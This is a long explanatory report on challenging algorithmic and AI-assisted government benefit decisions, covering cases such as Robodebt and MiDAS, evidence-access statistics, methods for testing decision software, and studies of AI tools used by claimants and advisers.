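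Staff had given ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The prompt did not define DEI, and it required an answer that began with yes or no and was shorter than 120 characters. With the prompt, and without access to ChatGPT's weights, the plaintiffs could point out that the model had never read the full application, that "at all" would catch projects with even a faint connection to DEI, and that nobody had asked whether the project was any good. A claimant who knew only that the government had "used AI" could have made only a general complaint about opacity.

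The judge who ruled the cancellations unlawful in May 2026 looked beyond the record that the agency put together. Otherwise, the prompts might never have come out, and the letters would have been the main evidence of the reasons for the cancellations.

The Arkansas home-care case concerned an older kind of computer program. The state's Medicaid scheme pays for carers who help disabled people at home to wash, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Some people lost much of their care although their condition had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

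Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several of them. Neither the nurses nor most officials could explain the results. The lawyers' questioning, and a review by the algorithm's designer of how the state was using it, revealed that the software vendor had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The program also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

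Neither fault would have been visible in the specification, because the computer was not running the designer's rules. Civio wanted BOSCO's code so that it could check for this kind of error. In Arkansas, the lawyers found it by questioning a witness who knew what the program should have done and had a professional interest in whether it did.

The clients won on a different point. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order blocking the algorithm because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. A judge permanently struck down the algorithm in 2018. The evidence of errors made the case look serious, but the clients could have made the same legal argument even if the program had worked perfectly.

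### "A human decided"

An agency that cannot rely on secrecy may argue that the software is irrelevant because an official made the decision. This defence has worked in Canada. The immigration department uses Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to display information from many visa applications in one spreadsheet and help officers write refusal notes from standard phrases. The department says that Chinook does not use AI or make decisions.

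In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that software had made the decision to refuse him a work permit. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision using material that software had assembled. It held that the only question was whether the decision was reasonable, and that it did not matter whether the department had used AI. That makes sense if the reasons are the officer's own, but if an officer picks a standard paragraph that the software offers, the court is reviewing the software's wording without knowing how it got into the file.

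The evidence that could settle this may no longer exist. In another case, a department official explained that Chinook did not keep an officer's working spreadsheet after the notes were entered in the main file. A reviewer can read the notes but cannot see what was on the officer's screen or how many applications he was handling at once.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65, similarly says that a qualified clinician makes every decision to refuse payment under WISeR, a pilot scheme that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies in the scheme use AI to help decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules before it pays for them. Medicare pays these companies a share of the money that refusals save, so the contracts matter as much as the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for records about the scheme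 and then sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get them. Patients may already be appealing against refusals while the lawsuit goes on.

To test the defence, a challenger could ask how often officials depart from the software's recommendation and how long they spend on each case. A low rate is ambiguous, because a careful official with an accurate tool would also agree with it nearly every time. Spending three minutes on an eighty-page file would be stronger evidence of a cursory review. Stewart suggests that the agency should have to justify the score if it influenced the official, and otherwise explain why it uses the system at all. An agency could answer that the tool only saves typing, as Canada says of Chinook, but then it has little reason to withhold the logs.

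### Do challengers with evidence win more often?

Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which someone contested an algorithmic decision, and recorded whether the challengers got evidence about the system and whether they won. Government benefits are one of seven fields in the survey, alongside others such as private employment, credit and social media platforms.

Of the 168 cases, 120 had ended. Challengers with full or partial access to evidence won 101 of 109 (93%), while those without access won one of 11 (9%). That win came from a campaign against California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits as suspected fraudsters. The agency relented because of public and political pressure, not evidence.

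Stewart himself notes that the gap between 9% and 93% does not show that access to evidence improves a challenger's chances by that much. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order discovery when a claim already looks strong. Claimants who get the evidence and find nothing wrong tend to drop the case before a ruling, and agencies with something embarrassing to hide tend to settle.

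Selection alone could create a large gap in win rates between challengers with and without access to the evidence. Suppose 90% of 100 strong cases and 10% of 100 weak cases win, whether or not the challenger gets access. If courts grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, challengers with access win 82 of their 100 cases and those without win 18 of theirs.

How Stewart found cases probably widens the gap further. He looked partly in regulators' published enforcement actions, including settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, which he also counts as wins. Regulators have the power to demand evidence, so their cases add to the wins among cases with access. Government agencies had access in all 34 of the resolved cases they brought.

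The definition of access also depends on the quality of the claim. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. Vague claims tend to fail regardless of access.

He coded all the cases alone. Two weeks later he recoded 50 of them and reached the same answer about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent, but a second person might have read the files differently. One of his tables lists 11 resolved cases without access and another lists 13. With so few such cases, the 9% figure is very uncertain.

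The unfinished cases matter too, because 17 of the 28 cases without access were still going on, compared with 31 of the 140 with access. If all 17 ended in wins and all 31 in defeats, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on undecided cases.

Challengers succeeded in 56 of 58 resolved cases with partial access and 45 of 51 with full access. Stewart attributes the difference to six lawsuits against social media platforms, which failed because American law protects platforms from liability regardless of the evidence. Challengers often succeeded by using outputs or patterns across many cases, without seeing the code. In 2023, for instance, the US employment regulator settled with the tutoring company iTutorGroup for $365,000 after the pattern of rejections showed that its hiring software filtered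 out older applicants.

Among challengers with access to evidence, the success rate was about the same whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost. Four cases prove little, but they are consistent with the limits of explanations described in the previous section.

### Records of a language model's work

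When a language model recommended the decision, the agency may not have the evidence even if it is willing to hand it over. The model usually runs on a vendor's computers, and the vendor keeps the weights. A software company that built the agency's tool on another company's model may have added instructions that the agency has never seen.

Access to a model's weights would not help most challengers. An expert can see which of the twenty or so weights in a twenty-factor fraud score hurt the claimant, but nobody can tell from a large language model's billions of weights why a claim was refused. Running the same model on the same file with the same prompt is more useful, and a vendor can allow this without disclosing the weights.

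But vendors often replace their models and may withdraw an old one within a year or two. Civio's request for BOSCO's code took seven years to reach a judgment. After such a delay, the model that produced a decision would probably be out of service. Its successor might recommend something else, and the successor's answer would be weak evidence for or against the original decision.

Even the same version of a model can give different answers to the same question, because it picks its words partly at random. Vendors let users turn this randomness down, but small differences can remain because of how their computers process many requests at once. If an agency has kept the file and the prompt but not the output, an expert could run the model 100 times and find that it recommends refusal 60 times. That would be good evidence that the recommendation was unreliable, but it would not show which recommendation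 the official received on the day.

An agency can avoid most of these problems by saving, for each case, the model's exact version, all the instructions it received, the documents it read, its settings, its full output, and whatever the official changed before signing. These records are mostly text and cost little to store. The agency's contract has to give it the right to them and require the vendor to keep the old version of the model available, or at least to warn the agency before withdrawing it so that the agency can test pending cases first. Stewart proposes that organisations keep logs for three years and that missing records count against them.

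## Testing whether the system got it wrong

Showing that a decision was wrong requires comparing what the program did with what the law requires, even when the records are complete. Claimants and reviewers can read the program's code, write their own version of the rules, change the inputs to see whether the result changes, or look for patterns across many decisions. Each method needs different evidence, and a single case may need more than one method.

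### Reading the code

An expert who reads disclosed code begins with the statute and lists the steps it requires. In the income example, the steps are to find each month's income, subtract 500 and reduce that month's benefit by the remainder. She then finds the lines of the program that carry out each step. If one of them divides an annual figure by twelve, she has probably found the error. Another part of the program may correct it later, so she runs an invented case to check. She also has to confirm that the agency was using this version on the day of the decision, which was not the case in Arkansas.

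An expert can prove from one line of code that a program gets a whole class of cases wrong, without opening any case files. Showing that the claimant belongs to that class also requires the claimant's own records. Code is less informative when the decision comes from a trained model. The code behind a fraud score may only multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results, and it can do this correctly even if the weights are indefensible.

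AI has made code much cheaper to read. Many agencies run decades-old programs in languages few programmers still know. *ForTress* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate Fortran, a language from the 1950s, into Python, and checks the translation rules with formal proofs. Translating 15 scientific programs cost $960, or about $64 each, compared with $1,721 for a language model working alone. Benefit programs contain more exceptions and dates than scientific ones and may cost more to translate, but even ten times that price would be much less than an expert's fee.

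The expert still has to check the model's findings, because a language model can misread a condition or describe one that does not exist. It helps to ask the model for the exact lines and for a test case that should trigger the error.

### Writing the rules again

A reimplementation, such as Civio's calculator for the electricity discount, is an independent program that applies the same legal rules as the agency's system. It requires only the law and the claimant's facts, so it is useful even when the agency discloses nothing about its system.

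The income example needs only a few lines of code. For each of the eight months on benefit, the program takes that month's earnings, subtracts 500 and counts the rest as overpaid. Given the woman's payslips, it returns 0, while the agency demands 4,000. The gap could come from different facts, a different reading of the law or a programming mistake. To narrow this down, she can enter the agency's figure of 1,000 for every month. Her program then also returns 4,000, so both programs do the same arithmetic and the dispute is about which monthly figures to use.

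This method cannot test a fraud score, because no statute specifies what the score should be. It also works badly for terms such as "medical necessity" that call for judgement.

Researchers rewrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, and found a mistake in existing software. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that the mistake was in the official program of the family benefits fund. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that it was in OpenFisca, a separate simulator, and that the Catala version matched the official program. As with Civio's app and BOSCO, a disagreement between programs does not by itself show which one is wrong.

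Language models can now write such programs, which used to take a lawyer and a programmer working together. *Closing the Loop* cites a trial in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, turned French tax law into Catala code, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code follows the language's grammar but can still calculate the wrong tax.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared eight language models with hand-checked rules on two requirements for British citizenship. The models decided the cases themselves instead of writing code. Every frontier model tested on the English-language requirement got all the cases right, while GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, got 48.8%, slightly worse than chance. An advice charity that picks a model by price could therefore give bad advice on rules that a stronger model applies correctly.

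Bae's test is closer to a real dispute. Korean agencies award subsidies to small and medium enterprises, and whether a company counted as one on a given date depends on a statute, a decree, its annexes and the transitional provisions attached to amendments. Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its results with the status that listed companies gave in 10,901 annual statements. The results matched in 83% to 86% of cases. Adding one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised the rate to between 89% and 90%. A claimant who gave a language model only the main text of the law would have missed that provision.

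Four language models then wrote their own versions from different selections of the legal texts, and no selection did better across all four. For three of the models, Bae's selection method seemed to help more when the versions were graded against Bae's own reading of the law than when they were graded against the companies' statements. If the grader misreads the law, a program that makes the same mistake can score well.

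The choice of test cases matters even more in a challenge to an agency. If the woman's lawyer tuned a program to match the agency's past decisions, the best-scoring version would average annual income. The test cases should instead come from sources such as tribunal rulings or worked examples in official guidance.

Benefit disputes also tend to concern earlier years, when the rules may have been different. Bae cites a test on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, in which nine language models strongly favoured the newer law. The lawyer should therefore supply the text in force at the time rather than rely on the model to recall it.

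A second reimplementation helps to find points on which the law is unclear. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares rival codings of the same law and uses their differences to generate borderline cases. In the income example, one version might count wages in the month when the woman earned them and another in the month when her employer paid them. The two versions would put January wages paid on 1 February in different months, and the tribunal can rule on that one question. A similar question reached an Australian tribunal in 2024, which found that the welfare department had apparently assigned someone's earnings to the wrong payment fortnights, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026).

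### Changing one input

In a counterfactual test, the challenger changes one input, keeps everything else the same and observes whether the decision changes. The test requires running the agency's system but not seeing how it works inside.

In the income example, the tester changes the months in which the woman earned her money but keeps her annual earnings at 12,000 and her eight months on benefit unchanged. The table assumes that the benefit is at least 1,000 a month.

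| How she earned 12,000 | Debt under the monthly rule | Program's demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 in each of the four months off benefit | 0 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 in every month of the year | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,500 in each of the eight months on benefit | 8,000 | 4,000 |

The demand stays at 4,000, so the program ignores monthly income. The law makes monthly income decisive, so the program is not applying the law, even though its figure in the second row is correct.

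An unchanged result could also mean that the test is not working, for instance because the system returns a stored answer. To check, the tester should also make a change that ought to affect the result. If she raises the annual total to 15,000, the monthly average becomes 1,250 and the demand should rise to 6,000. She also has to start where earnings enter the agency's records, because the averaging program accepts only an annual total. If she has access only to that program, she cannot change the monthly figures, but the lack of a field for them is itself evidence that the program ignores them.

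Like counterfactual explanations, these tests can miss a wrong entry in the claimant's record.

Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, giving the same outputs for the same inputs. Language models may not meet that standard, in which case running each version of a statement once proves little. Suppose a model reads a claimant's statement in clumsy English and recommends refusal, and a tester suspects that the English affected the result. She could run the original and a fluent version with the same facts 100 times each. If the model recommended refusal 60 times for the original and 40 times for the fluent version, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 experiments. With ten runs of each, 6 refusals against 4 could easily be luck.

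A second language model can rewrite the statement in dozens of styles in a few minutes, but a person has to check that no version changes the facts.

### A right to run the test

Usually only the agency can run its system, so a counterfactual test requires its cooperation or a court order. Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation" before any lawsuit. Someone who receives an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 variations of her case and would get back a score, a margin of uncertainty and her rank among other applicants, but not the model's weights or training data.

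The tests would have to run on the same version of the system that made the decision. Most people would not know which inputs to vary, so a standard set of 10 to 15 tests would run automatically and cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability.

In Stewart's example, a hiring program rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. This gives her grounds for appeal and requires the employer to justify the difference, though it does not prove unlawful discrimination. Stewart would also allow an appeal when a change that should be irrelevant moves someone by more than 15 percentile points. He chose that figure to exceed ordinary random variation, which he estimates at 2 to 5 points from informal tests.

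The design fits discrimination better than it fits benefit rules. Stewart's criteria all detect results that change when they should stay the same. With income averaging, the result stays the same when it should change, so the woman in the example could run all 50 tests without meeting any of the criteria. A version for benefits would also need to allow an appeal when a fact the law makes decisive does not affect the result.

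Stewart also does not place government benefits in any of his three tiers of access. He would give people direct access in fields such as employment, housing and credit, but would let only licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems. A claimant flagged by a fraud score would therefore have to find a licensed representative to test the system.

Stewart offers that restriction in answer to the objection that people would use the tests to cheat. By halving the range each time, someone could use ten tests to narrow the cut-off for a single factor from a range of 1,000 to about 1. Stewart replies that 50 tests would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs, and that testers have checked landlords for discrimination since 1968 without the problems critics predicted. But a fraudster may need to learn only which factor triggered his own flag, and people could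 pool their tests, a risk Stewart rates as medium to high. As with BOSCO, the objection is weak when the system applies fixed rules.

Organisations could cheat as well, by making the test version fairer than the real one, much as some carmakers designed engines to run cleaner during emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators carry out unannounced tests and require logs showing whether the system treats test queries differently.

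Privacy is a smaller problem, because the results contain no one else's records. But if the test version accepted any input, a claimant could enter a neighbour's details and see his fraud score. Limiting the tests to variations on the claimant's own file would reduce that risk, though a determined person could still change one field at a time until it matched the neighbour's.

Stewart's cost estimates are rough. About 4% of American credit users dispute their records each year, at $5 to $10 per dispute, and answering a European data access request costs 15 to 50 euros. If 4% of a million reviewed benefit claims led to a test at 50 euros, the tests would cost 2 million euros a year. This excludes the cost of building the test version and keeping old models running, which Stewart puts at under 10% of the cost of deployment.

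### Comparing many decisions

Comparing outcomes can reveal a faulty method even when nobody outside the agency can run or read the program. This requires enough similar decisions and a figure for the normal outcome to compare them with.

Suppose 5% of appeals of a certain type normally succeed, and 40 people appeal after the agency introduces new software. Two successes would be typical. If the new software is no worse than the old system and the appeals are independent of each other, the probability of exactly k successes is

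C(40, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(40−k),

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k appeals out of 40. The probabilities for zero to five successes add up to about 98.6%, so six or more have a probability of about 1.4%. Six successes would therefore be a good reason to investigate the software. They would not prove that it was at fault, particularly if someone was watching many kinds of appeal at once. Among 100 types in which nothing had changed, one or two would reach this level by chance.

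Appeals are also not a random sample of decisions. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 demands, 100 of them wrong. People who know they owe nothing are more likely to appeal, so say 20% of the wrongly charged people do, compared with 2% of the others. The tribunal then hears 20 good appeals and 18 bad ones. If it decides them all correctly, 53% succeed, although only 10% of the demands were wrong. If a charity's campaign raises the share of wrongly charged people who appeal to 40%, the success rate rises to 69% without any change in the software. An agency can also lower the success rate by conceding strong cases before the hearing.

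To estimate the error rate, someone has to take a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody challenged, and decide them again. With 400 decisions and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate would normally be within three percentage points of the true rate. Reviewers can rarely do this alone, because they need the files of people who never complained. A language model could sort thousands of tribunal rulings by the reason the claimant won, which would help show whether the successful challenges have a common cause, but those rulings don't cover the decisions nobody challenged.

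### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income in the same way as the income example, but over fortnights instead of months. It compared annual earnings from the tax office with what people on benefits had reported, and told them to explain the difference or repay. Staff had previously calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and the scheme produced that many in a week. Carney reports that it raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The method was based on the assumption that people earned the same amount all year. Austaxpolicy points out that this is unlikely for students, for example, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

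Tribunal members found the error early. On 8 March 2017, Carney, then a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. He did so four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging and 114 in which it accepted averaging, a 79% success rate for claimants. Other counts are lower because they cover different sets of rulings. Carney puts the number that found the scheme unlawful at around 210.

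Claimants and their lawyers could not have calculated such a rate. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where the cases would have become public, but it did not. People who won had their own debts set aside while the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

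The department could see the pattern in the tribunal's rulings, because its chief counsel received a list of them in April 2017 and an updated list in May, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The updated list included the March ruling, with a statement that there were no grounds to appeal it. A second department had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging was unlawful, but an official there withheld it when the Ombudsman first asked for legal advice in February 2017. The Ombudsman's report that April relied on an assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report in their defence.

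The scheme ended only after the Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. Repayments, cancelled debts and compensation have cost the government about 2.4 billion Australian dollars.

Tribunal members found the error by reading the statute, without needing source code or AI. Better tools might have helped count the affected debts. The department had not marked which debts were based on averages, so its staff later had to search files by hand for runs of identical fortnightly earnings. This took so long that nobody could do the same for internal reviews. If the earnings were in a database, a short script could run that search, though it would also flag people with a steady salary.

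Robodebt lacked a way to turn a ruling in one case into a change for everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish significant rulings, that officials tell senior staff about them, and that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The tribunal's replacement, which opened in October 2024, can publish anonymised rulings and must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

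Carney considers these reforms a real improvement for individuals but inadequate for the scheme as a whole, because the tribunal can report only the problems that reach it, and nothing guarantees that an agency will correct them. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when they use programs to make significant decisions, but they do not have to explain how the programs work.

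### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud as well as demanding money back. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS system compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent claimants an online questionnaire when the two did not match. Many had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud without any human review. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. In some cases MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over a quarter of the year, an averaging error like Robodebt's.

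The agency later rechecked 22,427 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, did not involve fraud. Of the findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. These figures are better evidence than a success rate on appeal, because the agency reviewed findings whether or not the person had complained. They measure false accusations of fraud, and some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid by mistake.

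Any one of these findings would have been easy to test with a payslip or an employer's letter. But many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, after the appeal deadline had passed. They needed notice that reached them, a chance to appeal late and someone with the power to reopen thousands of files at once. The recheck followed a federal lawsuit and pressure from state auditors. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a settlement of $20 million.

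## What AI tools do for claimants, and whether they win more cases

Even people who received MiDAS notices in time had to work out what to send, where and by when. Tools for claimants mostly help with those questions, and some do so without AI.

### From the letter to the hearing

Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, shows what a tool can do at each step. An assessor awards points for difficulty with everyday activities, and a claimant needs 8 points for the standard daily living rate. Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives a man 6 points and refuses his claim.

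A tool can first pull the date, the score for each activity and the reasons out of his letter. It could also check the letter for defects. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (2026) describes a project that tried this on eviction notices, in which a wrong or missing entry may give the tenant a defence. Landlords send those notices, but agencies' letters must also include certain information, such as the right to appeal.

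The next job is to find the deadline and the rule. He has one calendar month from the date on the letter to ask the DWP to reconsider, according to the *PIP Mandatory Reconsideration Request Letter Tool* from Advicenow, a British legal-information website. If the DWP refuses, he has one month from the date of that notice to appeal to a tribunal, according to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a PIP decision*. The rules award 2 points to someone who needs an aid to cook a simple meal. He has to sit on a high stool to cook, but the assessor gave him no points for it, so applying the rule would bring his total to 8 points.

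He then needs evidence, perhaps a letter from the occupational therapist who supplied the stool. Nava Labs, part of an American company that builds government software, is piloting a tool that checks whether a client's documents meet a programme's requirements (Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*).

The most obvious use of AI for claimants is drafting. Advicenow's tool puts together a letter from the claimant's answers and calculates the award they should have received, without a language model. A chatbot can write a letter from a loose description. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant who used AI to draft his challenge to a rent increase. The tribunal cut his rent by about $279 a month. He was challenging a private landlord, but he followed the same steps as someone challenging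 an agency, collecting comparable rents, applying the statute and filing the papers.

Before a hearing, a claimant can practise with a chatbot that plays the judge and asks how often they cook and what happens when they stand. This may calm them, but the tribunal may trust them less if they learn polished answers.

Immigration claimants often need translation as well. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a British asylum and immigration tribunal case about a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated, and how much weight such a letter deserves. A human translator can sign a statement of accuracy and answer questions about a disputed word. A claimant who uses a chatbot should at least file the original and have someone who reads both languages check the translation.

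### Chatbots, advice charities and companies

General chatbots are cheap, available at any hour and able to discuss any benefit in any country, but their answers depend on what the user types. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, cites a study of 3,847 questions that people put to a Czech legal chatbot. About 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. Only 3.4% combined facts, a specific request and a clear structure, as a lawyer's question would. An adviser would ask for the missing facts, and a good chatbot can too.

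Advice bodies build narrower tools and check them. The People's Law School in British Columbia runs Beagle+, a chatbot that answers from a library of legal information. In early tests on 42 hard questions, it was right about 70% of the time. After repeated corrections, the developers reported over 99% on 5,300 conversations that lawyers had reviewed, though the two figures are hard to compare because the questions were different. Alaska's courts had more trouble with a chatbot on inheritance procedure. Staff could not keep up with checking 91 test questions, so they cut the set to 16. Both projects needed lawyers' time long after the software was written.

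Other advice bodies give the tool to an adviser instead of the claimant. At Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, AI drafts the letter that confirms the advice a client has received. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that in pilots that produced over 500 letters, more than 45% needed no changes and another 47% needed only a few minutes' editing. Before a letter reaches the client, an adviser can catch mistakes that a claimant using a chatbot alone may miss.

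Companies sell help with appeals directly to the public. DoNotPay, an American company that began with a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, made it pay $193,000 after alleging that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) covers patients' use of AI against private health insurers. Those appeals are based on an insurance contract, so a high success rate would not show that the same service works against a benefits agency.

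### Trials with advisers

In the most informative experiment, *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people claim benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's food assistance rules, based on the kinds of mistakes government auditors find. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers chose how many suggestions were wrong.

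| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves, so the results do not go out of date when models improve. Caseworkers did little better with a chatbot that was nearly always right than with one that was right nine times in ten, because they often rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, they scored only 65% even with a perfect chatbot.

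Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, those who saw it scored about 18%, while caseworkers working alone scored 38%. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and the correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and their opinion of it was only 0.04. They had four years' experience on average, so a claimant reading about the rules for the first time is unlikely to do better at spotting a mistake.

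The test was easier than real work in some ways, since nobody had to come up with the questions. A working chatbot from Nava Labs got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of a sample it had to answer in its own words. In a separate 14-week pilot of that chatbot with 61 caseworkers, about 65% used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week, and use declined over time.

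The British charity Citizens Advice has a tool called Caddy that drafts answers for advisers, which a supervisor then checks. The government's case study, *Caddy*, says that 80% of the tool's drafts in a randomised trial needed no revision, that an answer took about four minutes, and that advisers with access were 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's problem. The last figure would be the most important, but Sargeant notes that the developers have not published the trial's size or methods, or anything about the clients' experience.

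An earlier American trial, from 2024, gave legal-aid staff paid AI tools for one or two months and randomly chose some for extra help, such as office hours and examples from colleagues. According to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*, 88% of those with extra help reported positive effects, against 62% of the rest. Since everyone had the AI tools, the trial tested only the value of the extra help.

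### Do claimants win more often?

Sargeant searched the British research and a selection of studies from abroad, and found none that measured whether an AI tool had changed people's legal outcomes. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is now running a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords and councils, and will measure whether fewer people become homeless and are owed help by a council.

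Until then, the evidence comes mainly from users' own accounts. The most striking figure is for Advicenow's letter tool, where 52% of users who answered its survey and had a result got a better award when the DWP looked again, compared with 23% nationally. Advicenow had 19 replies to its main survey and 57 to another. People who finish a letter tool may be more organised than average, and people who won may be more willing to answer a survey. Advicenow adds the 38% who succeeded on appeal to the 52% and concludes that 90% of users gained. That is correct only if the 38% is a share of all users. If it is a share of those still refused after the first stage, the total is about 70%.

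The evidence on chatbots is anecdotal. In a Benefits and Work forum thread, *Anyone used AI, Artificial Intelligence for applications*, an adviser mentions a client who used ChatGPT for his PIP reconsideration and won. But nearly one in four claimants wins at that stage anyway, and more than half of those who go on to a tribunal win there. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. Among posts that described a clear consequence, good results outnumbered bad ones by roughly 20 to 1. No court would produce that ratio, and it probably reflects who chooses to post. The comparison within the sample is more useful. Users reported a good result in 50% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer and in about 26% of those where the opponent had one.

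Evidence on human help is also thin. Taylor Wessing, a law firm whose staff take on PIP appeals for free, reports in *Further pro bono success in our disability benefits appeal project* (2025) that its partner organisation won 98% of its tribunal cases in a year. Advisers choose which cases to take, so the figure does not show how many of the same people would have won alone. Greiner and Pattanayak avoided that problem in a 2012 study of American unemployment appeals by randomly choosing who was offered help by Harvard law students. The offer made no statistically detectable difference to whether people won, and it delayed their cases by about two weeks. Many people without an offer found help elsewhere, which would have reduced any measured difference between the groups.

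### What 2.8 million lawsuits show

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares American federal court filings before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs who went to court without a lawyer ("pro se") rose from 11.33% before the release to 16.94% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter. Average quarterly filings without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while those with a lawyer fell by about 3%.

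The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three a year afterwards. This gradual rise fits a technology that spreads over time. The pattern held after adjustments for the pandemic, the court district and the type of case.

The share of cases filed without a lawyer rose from 28.16% to 35.60% in civil rights, but fell by 2.31 points in Social Security and 3.73 points in immigration, the two categories closest to challenges against benefit and immigration agencies. A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer self-represented people, because filings with lawyers may have grown faster. Lawyers who win Social Security cases can take a fee of up to a quarter of the overdue payments, so a claimant with a good case has a better chance of finding a lawyer. Social Security claimants also normally reach federal court only after the agency's own appeals, and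 these figures don't capture any help a chatbot may have given them at that stage.

Cohen-Sasson then looked at the text of 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, where the rise was largest. He could not observe who had used AI, so he scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged complaints whose combined score was above a fixed threshold. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also crossed it, so he subtracted that background rate. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the net increase was 13.9%.

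| Complaints without a court form, filed after ChatGPT | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Over before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

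The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did worse. The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in wins could easily be, because there were only about 3 wins in 47 judgments for flagged complaints and 28 in 333 for the others. Settlements and cases that the plaintiff withdrew are not counted as dismissals, and a plaintiff who used an AI-written complaint to get a settlement is not counted as a winner.

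Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the rise in filings or the dismissals, and the study's design could not show that it did. Other things besides chatbots changed after 2022. A flag is also only a guess about AI use, and someone who used a chatbot for research but wrote the complaint herself would probably not be flagged.

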